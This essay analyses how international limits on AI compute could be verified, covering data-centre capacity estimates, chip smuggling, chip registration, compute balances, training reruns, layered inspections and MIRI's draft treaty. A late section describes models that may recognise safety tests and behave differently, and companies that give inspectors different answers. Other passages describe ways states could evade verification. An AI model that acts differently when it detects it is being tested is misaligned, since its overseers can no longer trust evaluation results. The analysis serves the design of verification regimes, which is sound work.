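Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, as Cottier and Bye (2026) did in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. The researchers bought images of the site and counted the cooling units on each building. They set aside one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI servers, which left four buildings with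 an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of these seemed to be working, since in some images the cooling fans had coloured edges, which satellite cameras produce when something is moving.

Everything up to this point rests on equipment that the researchers could see, but they had to guess which chips were inside. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the mix of chips it had been selling about four months before the building opened. That gave 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each performing like about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

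The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. Estimates of China's warheads have the same weakness, since analysts can count silos but have to assume what is in them. Cottier and Bye point out that their estimate for Horinger would be about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. That share is plausible, but the estimate can't confirm Huawei's total sales, because it partly depends on them.

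Despite this uncertainty, Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its range. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The supply of advanced memory limits chip production, as the supply of plutonium limits warhead production. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

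These estimates are good enough to show that China is far behind the United States, but not to check a Chinese declaration. If China declared 40,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger but had 81,000, the declared figure would fall inside the published range. The undeclared 41,000 could perform nearly $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 100 days.

### Smuggled chips in a count based on sales

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves the smuggled chips out of its figure of 1.12 million for China. They are probably in the world total, because Nvidia recorded a sale when it delivered them to their first buyer. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so the public count includes them in the 3.36 million chips listed under other owners.

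Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The researchers added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. They also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000.

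The combined estimate has a wide 90 per cent range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI puts the share detected at between 10 and 80 per cent. If the known cases were all real, 80 per cent detection would imply a total of about 350,000, and 10 per cent would imply 2.8 million. Two alleged schemes also make up almost nine-tenths of the known cases, and most of the allegations are still unproven. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, studied six months of trade records and concluded that the records almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

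Separate data from customs records give some support to the central estimate of 660,000. Adding that to the 1.12 million that China made or imported legally would give it nearly 9 per cent of the world total, and Epoch AI's analysis of the customs records puts China's share at about 10 per cent. Epoch AI made both estimates, and they don't measure quite the same thing, but the customs figure is hard to reconcile with a share of only 5 per cent.

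A baseline built from official sales could therefore be roughly right for the world total but wrong for individual countries. China's declaration might leave out a third of its capacity, possibly without the government lying, since Chinese companies that bought smuggled chips have good reason to hide them. At the top of the range, smuggled chips alone would also exceed the bound of about a million on the largest hidden cluster. An amnesty for companies that register smuggled chips would probably add more of them to the count than a search would, though Washington would find it hard to accept.

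### Will detection fail, or does it only have to work once?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of verification to fail. As developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, an agreement has to lower its cap on operations to keep covering the same dangers. A lower cap extends the agreement to smaller sites, which are the hardest to find. They leave open whether new methods, or new combinations of existing ones, could find such small sites.

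They also describe a way to shrink the problem. If every new chip were registered at the factory and inspectors followed it to a declared data centre, no new chips could reach hidden sites. The parties would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. The method works equally well under a high or low cap, because inspectors track each chip individually.

It is much better to register chips early than late because the stock is growing so fast. Suppose a register that began at the end of 2025 missed one million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and the total went on growing 2.5-fold a year. That million would fall from 5 per cent of the total to 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two. If the register began two years later and still missed 5 per cent, more than 6 million would be missing. Hidden warheads, by contrast, become a larger share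 of an arsenal as a state dismantles the rest.

The hidden chips would still be a risk even as their share shrinks. A million H100-equivalents could perform about $7 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 100 days, and better training methods would let their owners do more with each operation. The chips will eventually wear out or become too slow to compete, but under an agreement that started today, the risk would last for years.

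Registration also needs the cooperation of every country that makes AI chips. TSMC's dominance helps, but Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend chips by March 2026, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or to records they could trust. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they assume such tracking works and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other. Their claim that tracking is technically sufficient is convincing for the next few years, because a factory for advanced chips would be hard to hide, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what governments would accept.

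The definitions would matter as much as they did under New START. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary graphics cards, and MIRI's draft would exempt clusters below its 16-chip limit from registration. A declaration could be complete under such rules and still omit many chips.

Even an incomplete register would make later discoveries easier to interpret. An unregistered chip that inspectors find today may have an innocent history of resale and poor record-keeping, but one made after registration became compulsory would mean that somebody had broken the rules. An unlisted serial number on a new missile would have shown the same thing under New START.

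## Checking what declared AI facilities do, and where the nuclear comparison fails

A complete register of AI chips would list where the chips are but not what they compute. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions may look the same as one used to train a banned model. States would therefore also have to declare how they use their chips, and inspectors would need ways to detect when those declarations are false.

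*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into parts that correspond to correctness and completeness. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and that it obeys the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work, both at hidden sites and on declared chips. Nuclear inspectors already have to look for undeclared work at declared sites, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. A cheater will use whichever gap is easiest, so even perfect checks on declared work achieve little if nobody measures what else the chips are doing.

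### Catching a false statement about use

Suppose a company declares that 10,000 H100s spent 100 days running a chatbot, when it actually used some of them to train a model. Inspectors could look for the missing work with a balance much like the one for plutonium:

$$U = C_{\text{performed}} - C_{\text{declared}}$$

Here $C_{\text{performed}}$ is inspectors' estimate of how many operations the chips carried out, $C_{\text{declared}}$ is the number the declared jobs needed, and $U$ is the number left unexplained. Power meters would help with the estimate, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. The company might exaggerate how much computing its chatbot needed, so inspectors would also look for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly or used too much power.

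As with plutonium, a small percentage error at a large site can hide a significant amount of computing. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days. If the inspectors' estimate were off by 5 per cent, the error would be about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough to hide three training runs of $10^{24}$ each. The same percentage error at a site ten times as large could hide ten times as much. Baker and colleagues accept that measuring chips from outside is imprecise and suits agreements under which some undeclared computing is acceptable.

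A company might instead admit to training a model but lie about the data or the method. To catch this, inspectors could rerun part of the training. The company would save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals and commit to them cryptographically, so that it couldn't change them later. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, load the copy from the start of each, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy.

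If 50 of a training run's 1,000 intervals were false, inspectors who reran 45 intervals would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false one, and would use 4.5 per cent of the original computing. If the company saved copies ten times as often and the same share of intervals were false, inspectors would need about 46 reruns for the same chance, using less than 0.5 per cent of the computing. Nuclear inspectors can't check past production this way. The IAEA could study South Africa's logbooks, but it couldn't run the enrichment plant again from 1978 to see whether the same amount of uranium came out.

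A rerun of an honestly declared job may not reproduce the original results exactly, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, which leaves a cheater some room. A company might also design data and code to pass the test without having done the work. A rerun can't reveal a job that the company never declared, so inspectors would still need the meters. They would also need cameras and visits to check that the meters are connected to the right chips and that the building has no hidden room.

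Few companies would hand a rival country their unfinished models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest doing the reruns on a small "trusted cluster". Inspectors would supply and guard its computers, while the company or its government would control everything that left the room, which might be only a pass or fail result. This resembles the information barriers researchers have built for warheads.

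### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. They interviewed 18 experts and considered agreements covering work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What could expose a false declaration | What exists | What needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip's own signed record of its jobs | Early commercial versions | Features that a state can't break, on chips both sides trust |
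| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Perhaps some suitable devices | Access to all traffic between chips, and software to interpret it |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | Unexplained power use, or results that inspectors can't reproduce | Basic meters and published rerun methods | Tests that resist forgery, better estimates, trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that staff would report their own government |
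| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that interviews work on well-prepared staff |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | Existing agencies | Findings that other countries can check |

Security features in the chips would give the most detailed evidence. A chip could block system software that inspectors had not approved, and the approved software could sign a record of every job. A feature called Confidential Computing could also let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used some of these versions in a trial with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

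These products may not withstand a determined government, which could have a chip's designer, manufacturer and owner all working for it. Even without that advantage, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024, according to Intel. If the chips already in use proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

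Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because inspectors can get them from a supplier they trust and attach them to existing chips. But a tap that reads all the traffic between chips would require new networking hardware, and simpler taps would capture only part of it. Precise power measurements might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

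The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and neither figure is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. A workforce that large could still keep a secret for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it took 14 years for a defector to expose it. A banned training run might take only a few months. AI companies may also need fewer people as their models take over more of the work.

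The best argument for this approach is that inspectors never have to trust the operator, and that defeating one layer can get a cheater caught by another. For example, a state that wanted to tamper with power sensors would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every evasion they identified. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

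The value of six layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape once in 64 attempts. If the three technical layers always failed together because they shared a flaw, and the three human layers always failed together because the staff were loyal, the cheater would escape once in four attempts. The real rate is probably somewhere in between.

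Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes much more progress. In early 2025, most of the problems they listed were getting little or no work. One of the few exceptions was the development of devices to monitor or restrict chips, supported by $4.1 million in grants. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. Under an agreement signed today, inspectors would have to rely mostly on informants, intelligence agencies and their own presence in the building.

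### What one draft agreement would require

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), relies heavily on that presence. It is meant to stop governments and companies, possibly for decades, from building AI that could destroy humanity, and it limits the number of operations in a training run.

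| Operations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No report needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Report in advance, with approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a country could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

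For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and estimate the number of operations. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began, but they could not take any data away. The method would also have to be on a list of approved techniques.

A new technical body would coordinate the checks under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions and would keep gathering its own intelligence, because neither would accept the other's word or leave its security to an international agency. But the council would also approve challenge inspections, and it could act only if its members agreed. Taken alone, that rule would let either country block an inspection on its own territory, so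 negotiators would need to close this gap.

Scher and colleagues include simple rules for when monitoring isn't good enough. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. Training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical.

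The draft is much stricter than most governments are likely to accept. Its ban begins below the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. It would also give American and Chinese inspectors a say over medium-sized training runs in every member country, including runs for products that compete with American and Chinese companies' models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Their draft is still useful because it shows how much a state would have to reveal to give its rivals strong assurance.

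### Nuclear weapons and AI, point by point

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main items to count | Warheads, missiles, fissile material | Chips, data centres, training runs |
| Makers | State programmes | A few private chip companies |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Lawful civilian uses | Some for material, none for warheads | Very many for chips |
| Useful life | Decades | Commercially, a few years for chips |
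| Copying the final product | Needs more fissile material | Almost free |
| Traces of past work | Waste, radioactive structures, dust | Only records, if anyone kept them |
| Amount needed | Limited by physics | Falls as methods improve |

Chips are easier to count than warheads but harder to monitor, because they also have ordinary uses. An undeclared warhead is itself a violation, but an inspector who finds a busy chip still has to establish whether it is helping to design a medicine, serving customers or training a banned model. Chips are more like the Soviet fermentation tanks that could grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons than like missile silos, and the treaty on biological weapons still has no inspectorate.

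Inspecting a privately owned AI facility could expose trade secrets as well as military ones. Governments already put inspectors in private businesses, though. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But an American company would probably find a Chinese inspector much harder to accept than an American one.

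One advantage of chips' short commercial life is that normal replacement could spread reliable security features through most of the world's data centres within several years, if chip designers developed them.

#### Models can be copied

Training produces a set of numbers called the model's *weights*. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once training ends, the chips keep no physical trace of what they computed. Nuclear archaeology therefore has no equivalent for AI training, and inspectors have to record the work as it happens or rely on the operator's files.

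This makes late discovery much less useful. South Africa could take its bombs apart and show inspectors the uranium. A state that admitted to training a banned model could delete it in front of inspectors but couldn't prove that no copy remained. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a system which detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Under New START, the United States could discover a small breach a year late and still respond in time, but a year might be far too long under an AI agreement.

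Copying also makes a true baseline impossible for models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and developers had released the weights of many of them to the public. MIRI's draft therefore does not call for recovering them and only forbids training them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

#### The amount that matters keeps falling

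Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They chose the limit of 16 unregistered H100s partly because those chips would need about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation. If methods kept improving at the estimated rate, then after one year the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one that takes $10^{24}$ operations today in about eight months. After two years they could do it in 81 days, and after three years in 27 days.

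Fissile material has no comparable trend. Better designs can reduce the plutonium in a warhead, but not by a factor of 27 in three years.

MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. That might work for research that depends on large experiments, but it would be far harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where they work. A researcher working on paper would still be much harder to monitor than a data centre. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most capable models and gain time to build defences before others could match those models. Their aim seems more realistic, although it would not deliver the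 long halt that MIRI wants.

Training limits also miss some improvements. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through ordinary use. That is harder to assume in late 2026, when AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies. An agreement might now have to require monitoring of what models do as well as how developers train them.

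### When a model recognises the test

Some proposed agreements would let a company release a model only after the model had passed safety tests. The layers described by Baker and colleagues could confirm that the company tested the declared model and reported the result accurately. But the result may be misleading if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently.

This is a practical concern, because some models' outputs already include remarks that the situation may be a test. These models may not behave differently as a result, but their good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

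Nuclear verification has nothing quite like this. The owner of a warhead may try to fool an inspector, but the plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. With AI, a company could report its results honestly and completely and still be wrong about its own model, so the danger that the declaration was supposed to rule out might remain.

Inspectors could make their tests look more like normal use, keep the questions secret and examine records of what the model did for real customers. Baker and colleagues warn that companies can also recognise inspectors, for example from their questions or network addresses, and give them different answers from those other users get. Limits on chips and training runs have an advantage, because a power meter's reading doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But they are a cruder guide to danger than tests are, so an agreement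 would probably need both limits and tests.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that better technology may not bring an AI agreement closer.

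To show that a training run stayed within a limit, an operator may have to reveal how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this to work out how quickly the operator's country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. The operator therefore restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which would expose more secrets. AI can speed up this cycle, because software that finds more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival collected years earlier.

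This is a serious objection, partly because two governments that both intended to comply could still fail to agree. After its enemies bombed safeguarded plants, Iran demanded that inspectors' information stay confidential, which shows that the fear can persist after a government signs an agreement.

But the cycle can end before talks collapse. If each new safeguard removes more doubt than it creates, the demands should shrink. New START's negotiators managed this by letting inspectors count covered warheads without measuring what was inside. Negotiators of an AI agreement could seek similarly modest measurements, such as whether a chip is on or how fast its cables carry data. Daley's argument is strongest against agreements like MIRI's draft, under which foreign inspectors would see a company's training code and data.

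To slow the cycle, Daley proposes a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this *filterability* and admits that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. He also wants experts to test likely evasion methods in advance, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

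He also considers a less demanding bargain in which each country would only declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. Both could go on developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. This seems easier to negotiate than a cap. It would still have little appeal for a country that expected a short lead to become permanent, since the warning would help its rival.

### What past treaties suggest about inspectors

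Under the INF Treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement as one of several models for inspecting AI in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026. They use a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

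In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring and visits sites when something looks wrong.

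This design has practical advantages, since a hundred governments can't all inspect one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda. But the database records what treaties contained, not which methods caught cheaters. The samples are also small. The percentages would fit 18 of 38 mechanisms in larger treaties and 3 of 61 in two-party ones. Even in the larger treaties, more than half of the mechanisms did not use an international body's inspectors. For a first agreement between the United States and China, the same data point towards each country inspecting the other.

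Their most original proposal is that unusual data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Governments have often avoided accusing a state with a powerful protector, and nobody is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, even in Syria. An automatic trigger would remove that political choice, but it would need a very low rate of false alarms. If 1,000 data centres each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year, nearly seven times New START's annual quota.

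Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list problems that the old treaties didn't have to solve. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1997 procedures for chemical weapons still mostly work, but AI changes so quickly that inspectors might have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months. The Votkinsk method has a more basic limit, because it relied on the fact that a missile had to leave the factory in a large vehicle. Guards at a data centre's gate could stop someone removing a rack of chips, but they couldn't stop someone copying a model out over a network cable.

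### What governments were discussing in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a proposal for verifying limits on AI, although the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the presidents' summit in Beijing in May and describes verification as one likely source of friction. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development.

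China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two sides did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. ABC News' account of their statements, *China and the US agree* (2026), mentions no inspections or other means of verification.

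According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he and President Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, since a satellite can't show whether a person or a program approved an attack.

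The incident channel will depend on what each government chooses to report, much as New START's notices would have without inspectors or satellites. The exchange on testing could be more useful for verification, because American and Chinese experts could try out power meters, reruns and trusted clusters together before their governments agree on any limits. The international Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas later used to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI but warns that this time the work can't take decades.
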